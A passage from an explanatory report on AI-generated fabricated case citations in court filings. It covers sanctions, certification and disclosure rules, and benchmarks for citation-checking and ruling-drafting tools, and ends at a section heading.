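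No published rate of fabricated case citations seems to exist for any model later than GPT-5.1, which dates from late 2025. The closest evidence concerns academic references. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises an analysis, reported by *Nature*, that repeated older tests on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models almost never cited academic sources that don't exist. This is encouraging, but the analysis had not been peer reviewed, and case law may be harder because much of it is in subscription databases.

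### Why the checking can grow while the rate falls

Newer models put more citations into each document and choose less familiar cases. Other decisions had cited the typical case in GPT-3.5's output more than 500 times, compared with a median of 105 times for one GPT-4o version. A less familiar case may suit the argument better, but a clerk is less likely to recognise it and has to look it up.

Cheaper drafting can also lead to more filings. Liu and colleagues compare this to the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. Suppose a court receives 1,000 briefs a year with eight citations each, and 6% of the citations are fabricated. A few years later it receives 1,500 briefs with 16 citations each, and the rate has dropped to 2%. The court still receives 480 fabricated citations a year, but they are now spread among 24,000 citations instead of 8,000. At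 three minutes per citation, checking them all takes 1,200 hours instead of 400.

If the person who files a brief doesn't check its citations, the other side's lawyers, the clerks and the judge have to. An opponent without a lawyer may have no practical way to check them.

### What the Charlotin database counts

The best-known count of these cases comes from Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher who started a public database in 2025. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, puts the count at 2,334 in late November 2026, slightly above the 2,293 that Williams cites.

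Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database tracks decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. It excludes mere allegations, except for a few decisions by judges in which somebody alleged AI use without confirming it. The database counts each decision once, so *Mata* is a single case although its entry lists ten fabricated authorities.

The total leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, that a judge ignored, or that a lawyer withdrew before any ruling. Charlotin finds cases through tips, targeted searches and automated extraction, and his coverage is strongest in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. A country may have few entries because its lawyers are careful or because it publishes few decisions.

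The total is also not a rate, because nobody has counted how many filings courts examined to find those 2,334 cases. A research team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University calculated a rate for scientific papers by using software to check 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers. According to Spider's Web, the share of papers with a suspicious reference rose from about one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026. Two experts examined 400 of the flagged references and confirmed 85.8% as fictitious. A court could measure its own rate by checking every citation in a random sample of filings. By the arithmetic used for the housing court's evictions, finding no fabrications in 299 filings would be enough to rule out a rate of 1% or more.

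Sources disagree about whether filings with fabricated citations are becoming more common. Liu and colleagues write that they are "growing steadily", but their chart shows a cumulative total, which can't go down. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". But Legal Reader's figures from the database show more American cases in the first half of 2026 (574) than in all of 2025 (526).

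Some of the recent fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The database grew by 879 cases between mid-May and late November. If the second quarter's decisions were evenly spread, only about 700 of those cases were decided in that period, and the rest are older decisions he found late. The errors may also be changing. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, confirms the fall in the second and third quarters but reports that the scholar behind the figures warns the risks now extend further. If lawyers replace invented cases with misread ones, the count could fall while the briefs remain just as unreliable.

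### Sanctions from *Mata* onwards

In *Mata*, one lawyer used ChatGPT to find precedents for a passenger's injury claim against an airline, and a colleague signed the brief without checking them. The brief cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He punished them partly because they had defended the fake cases after the court questioned them.

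Later courts went further. In *Ayinde* (June 2025), the High Court in London referred lawyers to their professional regulators over invented authorities and warned that guidance alone would not stop the misuse of AI. Three months later, in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief full of invented quotations.

The law firm in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* had a written policy on checking citations, but it did not prevent the error, so guidance alone may not be enough. A court that wants assurance should ask for evidence that someone checked the citations, such as a list of who opened each cited case and when. The same applies to a court's policy for its own staff.

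In England, the problem has continued since *Ayinde*. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 25 cases in 2026 that involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). A senior crown prosecutor was among those who cited a non-existent case. The reference apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

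American penalties vary widely. A Massachusetts federal judge barred a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs over three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Keckley (2026) reports in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* that a Delaware magistrate judge found three lawyers at fault but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) describes *Mercante v. Tarzia*, in which a Brooklyn judge found a clear breach over one invented case but imposed no sanction. The lawyer had admitted the mistake, and another judge had already warned him.

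Judges tend to be more lenient with lawyers who admit to a fabricated citation than with those who hide it. This difference explains some of the variation in outcomes that LawDistrict calls inconsistent, and it gives lawyers a reason to correct errors quickly.

Whether sanctions deter lawyers is harder to establish. If checking a brief costs a lawyer $600 in time, the fine for a fabricated citation is $5,000, and the chance of being fined is 5%, the expected fine is only $250. A lawyer who weighed only those amounts would skip the check. Damage to the lawyer's reputation makes the real penalty considerably larger, but no penalty deters a lawyer who believes the cases are real. Liu and colleagues quote a court that found "lesser sanctions" had failed to deter lawyers. The decline in 2026 doesn't show whether sanctions work, because the models improved during the same period.

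### Certification, disclosure and existing duties

Sanctions come after the damage, so some courts want filers to confirm in advance that they have checked their citations. New York adopted Part 161 of its court rules in March 2026, effective 1 June. It permits AI and offers a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Under the model rule, anyone who files a document must carefully review AI-assisted work to make sure it contains no fabricated cases or statutes, and their signature certifies that they have done so. A lawyer may therefore face the certification rule before one New York judge and not before another.

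Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that from January 2027 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, will require lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations. If they break the rule, the court can treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document, decide the appeal against them or impose monetary sanctions. The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* explains that under the September proposal, filing a document would count as certification, without a separate form. This would add little work for filers, but they could certify without realizing it.

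Disclosure orders require filers to reveal that they used AI. One American federal court order, published by FindLaw, demands a certificate that names each AI tool and explains its use. The certificate could help a clerk decide which briefs to check first, but it becomes less useful as more filers use AI. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which software flagged AI-generated text in about 1% of those from 2023 and about 18% of those from 2026. Careless lawyers may skip both the disclosure and the checking that careful lawyers will do. Somebody who copied a case from an AI answer above their search results may not realise they have anything to disclose.

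Other courts think existing duties are enough. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing already promises that they have made reasonable inquiries and that the legal arguments have a proper basis. In *Mercante*, the judge interpreted this as a duty to read the cited authorities and confirm that they exist. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the South, declined to adopt a certification rule in 2024, then used its existing powers to fine a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026. According to Mondaq, the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, will not issue AI-specific standing orders either.

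The strongest reason to rely on existing duties is that they cover every false citation, whatever produced it. The Fifth Circuit's notice that it would not adopt its proposed AI rule mistakenly cited a procedural rule about bankruptcy appeals. The National Law Review found no evidence that AI was to blame, but anyone who had read the cited rule would have caught the mistake. A rule that applies only to AI-assisted documents can also lead to disputes over whether a grammar checker counts as AI.

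Some scholars think Rule 11 falls short. Alberto Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, questions how well it deters lawyers and proposes amending it. *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI* examines whether judges' disclosure orders merely duplicate the rule. A certification adds little to the legal duty, but it might remind people of that duty at the right moment. Researchers could use the Tenth Circuit's rule to test this by checking random samples of briefs from before and after January 2027, both there and in a circuit without such a rule, and comparing the changes.

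### Federal rulemaking in November 2026

No nationwide federal rule requires an AI certification. *Rules Suggestion* (Barksdale, 2026), a judge's email to the federal rules committee in May 2026, proposed adding one to Rule 11, modelled on a Florida provision, partly to stop individual judges from writing ever more standing orders of their own. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that the committee's papers for its 21 October meeting advised against an AI certification on the grounds that the current rule already gives courts the tools they need.

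Two proposals on evidence are also under discussion, though neither concerns citations. One would hold AI-generated conclusions to the reliability standards for expert testimony, and the other deals with faked audio and video. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that worries about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI have held up a wider project, and that officials are "inching toward mothballing" it. For now, a lawyer who works in several federal courts has to check the local rules and each judge's orders.

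### The burden on people without lawyers

LawDistrict found that 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves. That doesn't show they fabricate citations more often than lawyers do, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group makes. But any remedy will affect them heavily. Williams cites an estimate that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems, and for many a chatbot is the only help available. A chatbot can make an incoherent complaint clear enough for a judge to follow, but it can also add invented precedents.

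These filers are also the least able to check citations. Liu and colleagues note that these filers lack subscriptions to commercial databases and often don't know that AI can make up cases. Williams found no research on whether they can judge the quality of AI-written legal text. Threatening to fine them for skipping a check they don't know how to do is unlikely to improve their filings and might discourage some from bringing a valid claim.

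The penalties can also do more harm to people without lawyers than to lawyers, who can usually keep practising after paying a $5,000 fine. According to Charlotin's database, in June 2023, eight days before the fine in *Mata*, a Maine court dismissed the complaint of a person without a lawyer over two fabricated cases and other misrepresentations, and awarded costs. A tenant who loses a defence this way could lose their home.

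The duty to check citations should apply to everyone, including people without lawyers. Exempting them would be unfair to their opponents, who may not have a lawyer either and still have to answer the false citations. When someone without a lawyer makes a first mistake, the court can disregard the invented case, explain the problem in plain language and allow a short time for correction. It can keep fines and dismissal for people who repeat the conduct or lie about it. Lawyers are trained and professionally obliged to check, so a court can reasonably penalise them the first time.

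Courts can also make citations easier to check. They could add a warning to filing forms that chatbots invent cases, with a link to a free database such as CourtListener. Because free databases don't contain every decision, a court shouldn't treat a failed search as proof of fabrication. It should ask the filer where the case came from before imposing any penalty.

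## Checking citations and measuring the software that does it

Checking a citation involves several checks, from whether the case exists to whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Software does some of these checks well and others badly, so an evaluator should measure its accuracy on each separately.

### The checks in order

A full American case citation gives the parties' names, the place where the case begins, the page that supports the point (which lawyers call the pincite), the court and the year. In "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)", the pincite is 767. Some citations also record what happened to the case later, such as a reversal. Liu and colleagues point out that a citation is correct only if all these parts fit together.

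The same eight steps work for a party's filing and for a court's own draft.

| Step | What software can do | What a reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List every citation, with the claim and any quotation attached to it | Most of the work | Look for citations in unusual formats that the software missed |
| 2. Confirm that the case exists | Look it up in a database | Search elsewhere if the database has no match |
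| 3. Match the name, court and year to the reference | Compare them with the database record | Decide whether a difference is only a typing error |
| 4. Find the cited page | Find it, if the database has page numbers | Open a version with page numbers if it doesn't |
| 5. Compare the quotation with the original | Compare the words | Judge whether omitted words change the meaning |
| 6. Read whether the case supports the claim | Suggest passages and flag doubtful claims | Read the passage in context and decide |
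| 7. Check that the case is still good law | List later decisions that cite it | Read whether they overrule it on this point |
| 8. Look for missing authority | Suggest further cases | Research the question without relying on the draft |

The early steps are quick and can make the later ones unnecessary, since nobody needs to check a quotation against a case that doesn't exist. But a citation can pass the first five steps and still be useless. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real source must also support the particular claim in the right jurisdiction, at the right date and at the right stage of a case. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis fall short of this standard. Asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity, for example,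 a tool might answer that the state's courts disagree and cite a real case that doesn't support that answer.

Step 7 catches a different error, which is relying on law that has been overruled. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer in which Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test from *Casey*, an abortion case that the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* quotes a stranger example, in which the same product presented a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it.

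Missing authority is the hardest problem for a court's own draft. When a party's brief leaves out an important case, the other side may supply it. But the parties usually don't see a draft order before the judge signs it, so someone at the court who hasn't read the draft should search for the controlling cases. The court should also check the citations in the final version, because editing can move a citation away from the claim it supported.

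### How the Princeton benchmark works

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,300 excerpts to measure how well software finds false citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are short statements of what a case held, which LLMs had written for an earlier study. The researchers checked these by hand in Westlaw and found only 42 of them correct.

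The table shows how the researchers created each kind of error and what share of the errors two systems found. One system is GPT-5 in the researchers' own search software, and the other is Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made agent, running Opus 4.8.

| Error | How the researchers created it | Number | GPT-5 recall | Claude Code recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Random numbers in a series of law reports that doesn't exist | 158 | 100% | 93.5% |
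| Mismatched name | The name or reference of another real case | 189 | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | An earlier page of the same case | 177 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | One or two words replaced with synonyms | 167 | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated holding | A claim altered by an LLM, or a wrong statement from the earlier study | 416 | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Both systems are agents, meaning the LLM chooses its own searches and reads the results before deciding what to do next. In the researchers' software, the agent lists the citations, quotations and claims in an excerpt. It then looks up each citation in CourtListener, opens the opinion and searches it for the quoted words. It can also search the web. After every action, it updates a record that marks each item as correct, false or undecided. It stops when it has finished or has taken 30 steps.

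GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, although half the excerpts contain no more than two case citations. Search tools raised its recall from 58.2% to 84.4%. In about 37% of its misses, the agent ran out of steps before verifying the citation. In another 31%, it gave unusable output, stopped early or overlooked part of the text. Both problems could get worse in a complete brief. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations, and checking it would take over 4,000 steps at the rate in the test.

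The perfect score on non-existent citations is not very impressive, because the planted citations name impossible sources, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*. A tool could catch them using only a list of genuine law reports. Chatbots often invent a case in a real series, as happened in *Mata*. A court that tests a checking tool should therefore also plant believable citations, with a real series and volume but a page on which no case begins.

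The score for misstated holdings also warrants some caution because 258 of the 416 examples are wrong statements by older LLMs. A lawyer's slight exaggeration of a real holding may be much harder to spot than those.

### What an F1 of 55% means for a court

GPT-5's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 55.0%. If a vendor reports only F1 and recall *R*, a court can work out precision *P* by rearranging the formula:

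P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41.

This works only if both figures count the same thing. Here they do, because both are based on passages that the model flagged as false, in the same 390 test excerpts. Liu and colleagues also report the precision directly, as 40.8%, so about six in ten of GPT-5's flags were wrong.

Claude Code had the best F1 score, 68.8%, with a precision of 76.1% and a recall of 62.8%. Its flags were right far more often than GPT-5's, but it missed more than twice as many errors. A court that wants to catch as many false citations as possible might sensibly choose GPT-5 despite its lower F1 score.

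Precision would fall sharply on ordinary filings, because about 25% of the benchmark's citations were false (1,107 of 4,499), and the share in most briefs is surely much smaller. If the test excerpts had the same share of false citations as the benchmark, and each flag concerned one citation, GPT-5 raised about 40 false flags per 100 correct citations and Claude Code about six. The table applies those rates to 1,000 citations.

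| False citations per 1,000 | Correct flags among all flags, GPT-5 | Correct flags among all flags, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 246, as in the benchmark | 208 of 509 (41%) | 155 of 203 (76%) |
| 50 | 42 of 422 (10%) | 31 of 92 (34%) |
| 10 | 8 of 404 (2%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |

The tool can still be useful at a precision of 2%. At three minutes per citation, checking its 404 flags takes about 20 hours, compared with 50 hours for all 1,000 citations, though the court would miss two of the ten false citations. With Claude Code, the court would spend three and a half hours but miss four. Three minutes is enough to look up a case but not to read whether it supports a claim, so false flags on holdings take longer to check.

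The rate of false flags may also differ in a housing court, where the briefs are shorter and cite different cases. A court can measure the rate by running the tool on filings whose citations its staff have already verified. The court should report false flags per 100 correct citations, because that figure doesn't depend on how common fabrication is.

### Checking a claim against the full opinion

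An agent in the Princeton test can miss an error because it can't find the case or because it misreads the opinion. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) isolates the second problem by giving each model the complete opinion. It tests seven models on 3,396 claims about 85 decisions from 2024 and 2025 by the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. Each claim is written like the short explanation that lawyers put in brackets after a citation.

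The opinion supports a quarter of the claims, contradicts half, and neither supports nor contradicts the remaining quarter, which are labeled "not found". An LLM with access to the full decision wrote the claims. It contradicted the opinion by, for example, reversing the outcome or attributing the majority's view to a dissenting judge. For the "not found" claims, it added a plausible detail, such as the length of a defendant's sentence or a precedent that the court never mentioned.

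The seven models' accuracy ranged from 81% to 97%. Together, they accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, compared with 15.4% of the claims that the opinion didn't address. Llama 3.3 was right 81% of the time but accepted almost half of the claims that the opinion didn't address. Because overall accuracy doesn't fully show this difference, a court that buys a checking tool should ask for separate figures on contradicted claims and claims the opinion doesn't address.

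The models wrongly rejected only 2.2% of the supported claims. If 50 in 1,000 claims had no support in the cited opinion, the average model would flag about 42 of them and 21 supported claims, a precision of 67%. GPT-5's precision at the same base rate was about 10% in the Princeton calculation. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but having the full text probably prevents many false alarms.

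The best score may be somewhat inflated because Demir and Canbaz used the top-scoring model, Gemini 3 Flash, to collect examples from real briefs and apparently also to write the claims. Some labels are also debatable. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", while the opinion gave only the number of the statute that makes this a crime. The benchmark counts an answer of "supported" as a mistake because the opinion doesn't contain those words. A lawyer who knows the statute would probably accept the claim, so a court should decide how to label such cases before it tests a tool.

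Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, since all seven were wrong on only eight claims. A simple majority vote might not help much. For 158 claims, or 4.7%, at least four of the seven models were wrong, while the best single model was wrong on about 3%. Sending a claim to a reader whenever any model flags it would catch more errors, but staff would have more false alarms to clear.

### Models that answer from memory

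*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models without access to any database. Its 23,646 tasks were built from 1,000 American opinions. In one type of task, the model reads a lawyer's question based on a real case and has to name the authorities that the court cited. In another, it gets some of those authorities and has to supply the rest. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.80 and 6.35 out of 100 on these two types.

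These scores slightly understate the models' accuracy. The answer key contains only what the court cited, so a real and relevant case that the court didn't mention counts as an error. Still, the models rarely declined to answer. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of the low-scoring answers named a specific case or citation.

Chen and colleagues then told three models not to guess. The share of low-scoring answers that named an authority fell from 100% to 62.7% for one Llama model but hardly changed for Mistral. None of the three became noticeably better at finding the right citations. An instruction like "do not invent cases" can make a tool more cautious, but it can't supply a reference the model hasn't learned.

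The models score higher, from about 41 to 76, when they only have to check a citation, and the scoring rules explain much of the increase. A model gets five points for accepting a correct citation and one point even when it misses an error. If half the citations are correct, a program that always answers "no error" would score 60. Of the 21 models, only SaulLM-54B, which was trained on legal text, scored higher than that.

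Models scored 67 to 96 on a separate task, deciding whether a cited case fits a legal principle. But the researchers picked the wrong cases at random, and in their published example the right case appears in the text just before the question about the wrong one, so a model can answer without knowing any law. The benchmark gives little reason to trust a checker that has no access to a database.

### How often commercial research tools fail

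The Stanford study's error rates of 17% to 33% come from a 2024 test. Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to three research tools and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that didn't support its claim.

| Product | Accurate answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | Some answers relied on overruled law |
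| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | Hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two |
| Ask Practical Law AI | Under 40% | Incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries |

People often misread the 17% to 33% as a rate of invented cases. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), for example, reports that the study found "fabricated citations" in that share of responses. Most tests of research tools also count a wrong answer with a genuine citation as an error, so a court should know which kinds of error a reported rate includes. The difference also matters for marketing claims, because an answer can be wrong even when every case it links to is real. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", according to an early version of the study, *Legal RAG Hallucinations*.

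These results are now out of date. LLRX notes that the study came before LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel that August. Two later tests produced conflicting results.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that compare the laws of all American states. It used 1,647 yes/no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business. Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Westlaw AI answered yes too often, and half of its yes answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI had a recall of 29%, so it missed about seven in ten of the laws it should have found, which is a serious weakness for anyone who uses it to look for missing authority.

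The answers also depended on how the researchers used the product. For 24 questions, they asked Lexis+ AI about all states at once and then about three states at a time. Half of the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to shorten the explanations they gave it, which may have lowered its score.

A research tool called STARA came first with 83%. Some of the researchers had helped to build it, so others need to confirm the result, but the researchers' check of its mistakes is still valuable. The answer key came from lawyers at the US Department of Labor, who spend more than six months on each edition. Of STARA's 181 apparent false alarms, 135 were real laws that the lawyers had missed. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The researchers didn't make the same full correction for the commercial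 tools, so the 92% isn't comparable with those tools' 58% and 64%. In a smaller check, five of 47 apparent false alarms from Westlaw AI were correct, as were three of eight from Lexis+ AI.

The other test found much better performance. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that both legal and general AI products matched or exceeded lawyers' accuracy on research questions. Both results could be right, because a tool can answer a typical question well and still fail to find every relevant law in fifty states. Courts need to know about both abilities.

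Williams also mentions a study in which law professors generally preferred AI answers on contract law to answers by other professors. A preference is weaker evidence than a check of each citation. None of these tests measures the current error rate of a court's own product on that court's questions. The court can roughly estimate that rate by putting 100 recent research questions to the tool and comparing the answers with memos its staff have already verified.

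### Closed databases limit every checker

American court opinions are in the public domain, but no free service contains them all. The federal courts' system, PACER, charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers charge up to $100 per query. CourtListener, a free service, doesn't show whether a case is still good law. About 10% of the citations in the Princeton team's original briefs had no match in CourtListener. Many of these used Westlaw's or LexisNexis's own numbering, which CourtListener often can't resolve even if it has the opinion.

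Another obstacle is that many free copies of opinions lack page numbers, because commercial publishers add them when they format the text. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. This helps explain why even GPT-5 found only about half of the wrong page citations. A better model working from the same copies would still have this problem.

The missing cases also cause false alarms. The test set contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. The better systems looked for other evidence. GPT-5 correctly accepted a citation to an unpublished decision from South Carolina after finding a later federal court document that cited the same case. Claude Code often searched for the opinion by its content, which avoids false alarms but doesn't confirm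 that the reference number is right.

A vendor's error rate depends partly on its database. If the database lacks 10% of real cases and the tool treats every missing case as fabricated, it will report a 10% fabrication rate for a brief with no false citations. Before comparing two tools, a court should ask which courts and years each one covers, and test both on real cases that are hard to find as well as on famous ones.

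Canada has largely avoided this problem. Its free public database, CanLII, covers all Canadian courts and is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. An Ontario tribunal could therefore say that checking whether an AI-cited case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". An American judge can't fairly expect the same check from someone who has no subscription.

### The cost of a false accusation

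Chen and colleagues gave reviewers four categories for citations that were not in the answer key: the case may be invented, the citation may contain an error, the case may be real but irrelevant, or the answer key may have omitted a real and relevant case.

Ordinary typing errors can look like fabrication too. The Princeton agent found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made themselves in the old briefs, including a citation to volume 216 of a law report instead of 276. A judge would probably have ignored or corrected such a slip before 2023, but today it could lead to an order to explain an apparent AI fabrication.

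False flags could affect many honest filers. If 10% of real citations are missing from the database and a tool flags a quarter of those, as GPT-5 did, it wrongly flags about 2.5% of all correct citations. A brief with 15 correct citations would then have about a 32% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. At Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate, the chance would be about 65%.

Nobody seems to have measured how much harm these accusations do. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription can usually answer one in a few minutes, but a tenant without a lawyer may have to pay for a search or travel to a law library, perhaps while preparing for an eviction hearing. If the tenant can't find the case in time, the judge may disregard a valid argument or trust the rest of the filing less. Liu and colleagues warn that the threat of sanctions, without a reliable way to verify citations, could make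 people without lawyers give up AI. For some, hiring a professional might become cheaper and less risky than representing themselves.

A court can reduce this harm with little effort. The tool should report "no match in CourtListener" instead of "fabricated", and list the databases it searched. A clerk should then search a second database for the party names and docket number before anyone contacts the filer. The court usually has a commercial subscription, so it can do this more easily than the tenant. If the clerk still finds nothing, the court can ask the filer about the source, without mentioning AI or sanctions in the first letter.

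## Testing a tool that drafts rulings

Even if every case it cites is real, a draft ruling can misstate the facts, ignore a defence or make an order that the law doesn't allow. To find these errors, lawyers have to score whole drafts against the case file. That takes much longer than checking a triage tool's flags, so a court can test the drafting tool on fewer cases and has to choose them carefully.

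### What to score

Before anyone sees the tool's output, two lawyers should read each test file and write an answer key. The key lists the important facts with page references, the contested issues, each side's best argument, the controlling authorities, and every order a judge could lawfully make. Without the key, scorers would miss omissions as easily as any other reader of the draft.

The scoring sheet below uses the same three severity grades as the housing court's statement of use.

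| Criterion | What the scorer checks | Minor | Serious | Grave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Each statement matches the record | Misspelled witness name | Wrong amount of rent owed | An admission that a party never made |
| Authorities | Each one exists, is still good law and supports the point | Wrong page number | Real case that doesn't support a side issue | Outcome rests on an invented or overruled case |
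| Contested issues | Every issue in the key has an answer | Answer in the wrong place | No answer on legal costs | No answer to a defence that could decide the case |
| Best arguments | Each side's strongest argument appears fairly | Missing detail | Answer to a weaker version of the argument | A party's central argument turned into its opposite |
| Reasons | The reasons lead to the result | Unclear sentence | Gap that the judge can fill from the record | Reasons that support the other side |
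| Order | The order is lawful, complete and matches the decision | Typing error in the heading | No date for payment | Eviction of the wrong tenant |

These are examples, and an error's grade depends on its effect on the particular case. A wrong date may be harmless in a summary of the case history but serious if it makes a timely appeal look late.

Two lawyers should score each draft independently, and a third should settle any disagreement about a grave error. They should record each mistake once, under the criterion where it starts. Otherwise one overlooked letter could count three times, as a factual error, a weak statement of a party's case and a gap in the reasons.

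### Why a grave error should fail the whole draft

Suppose the scorers instead gave up to ten points for each criterion and took the average. A draft with full marks on five criteria and zero for the order would score 8.3, even if the order evicted the wrong tenant. A tool that wrote three drafts like this and 97 perfect ones would average 9.95. It would rank above a tool that averaged 9 because of clumsy wording and wrong page numbers, even though none of the second tool's orders did any harm.

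When scores are averaged across criteria, good work on one can offset bad work on another, but accurate citations don't help a tenant who has lost her home. A court should therefore fail any draft with a grave error, as the Polish examiners did, and report the share of drafts that failed. Points are still useful for comparing the drafts that passed.

### A short draft, scored

Everything in this example is invented, including the law. A court made an eviction order on 2 March over unpaid January rent. The tenant had 14 days to apply to set it aside, but applied on 23 March. Her file contains a receipt for the January rent and a letter showing that she was in hospital from 9 to 20 March. The landlord argues that her sister could have applied for her.

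Under *Marsh v. Dunmore*, a court must refuse a late application unless the tenant shows good cause, which depends on the reason for the delay and the strength of her defence. Tenants also get seven days' notice before any eviction. The tool produces this draft:

> The court made the eviction order on 2 March. The tenant had 14 days to apply to set it aside but applied on 23 March, nine days late. She claims to have been in hospital but has produced no evidence. As the landlord points out, her sister could have applied for her. Under *Marsh v. Dunmore*, the court must refuse a late application. The court refuses the application and allows the landlord to evict the tenant today.

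| Criterion | Finding | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The application was seven days late, not nine | Minor |
| Facts | The hospital letter is evidence, and the draft denies that any exists | Grave |
| Authorities | The draft leaves out the exception for good cause | Grave |
| Contested issues | The draft doesn't consider the rent receipt | Grave |
| Best arguments | The tenant's case looks weak because of errors already counted | No separate error |
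| Reasons | The refusal follows from what the draft says about the facts and the law | No separate error |
| Order | The tenant gets no notice | Grave |

The draft fails, although it is clear, well organised and cites a case that exists in the invented law. A reader could work out from the draft alone that the application was seven days late. An experienced housing judge would probably also spot the missing exception and the missing notice. But even that judge would have to open the file to find the letter and the receipt.

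A judge could still lawfully refuse this application, for instance because the tenant could have applied online from hospital. If the original judge refused it, a test that compared only outcomes would count the draft as correct.

### Closed cases with the ruling withheld

The basic test uses cases the court has already decided, so that a bad draft can't hurt anyone:

1. Draw a random sample of closed cases of the types the tool will handle.
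2. Remove the ruling and everything that entered the file after it, such as appeal papers that quote it.
3. Make sure the tool can't find the ruling in its legal database. A model may also have seen published rulings in training, so recent or unpublished ones are safer.
4. Give the tool the instruction that judges will use. If they will decide first and tell it the outcome, the test should do the same.
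5. Score the draft against the answer key, and only then compare it with the original ruling.

If the tool's draft conflicts with the court's ruling, a senior lawyer should decide which is wrong, because courts can miss defects too, as they did in the Los Angeles debt cases.

This test measures how often the tool makes errors, including omissions, on ordinary files. Its estimates are imprecise for rare errors. If three of 60 drafts contain a grave error, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. The test also can't show whether a judge would have caught the three errors.

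### Blind comparison with clerks' drafts

A court also needs to know whether its clerks draft better rulings than the tool does. It can have clerks draft rulings from the same files and give both sets to lawyers who don't know who wrote which. The comparison should use the clerks' first drafts, because a judge has already corrected the published ruling. Before the lawyers score the drafts, the court should put them all in the same format and remove features that show which ones the software wrote, such as automatic links. It can also ask the lawyers to guess whether a clerk or the tool wrote each draft. If they are right much more than half the time, the scoring wasn't really blind.

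Suppose the court compares 60 pairs of drafts, and in nine of them only one draft has a grave error. The tool wrote the bad draft in seven of those pairs and the clerk in two. Nine coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time, so the court would need more cases before it could conclude that the tool is worse.

The comparison can't detect mistakes that the tool, the clerks and the answer key all share. Scorers may also prefer the more polished draft, so they should finish the error sheet before they record any overall preference.

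### Planted traps

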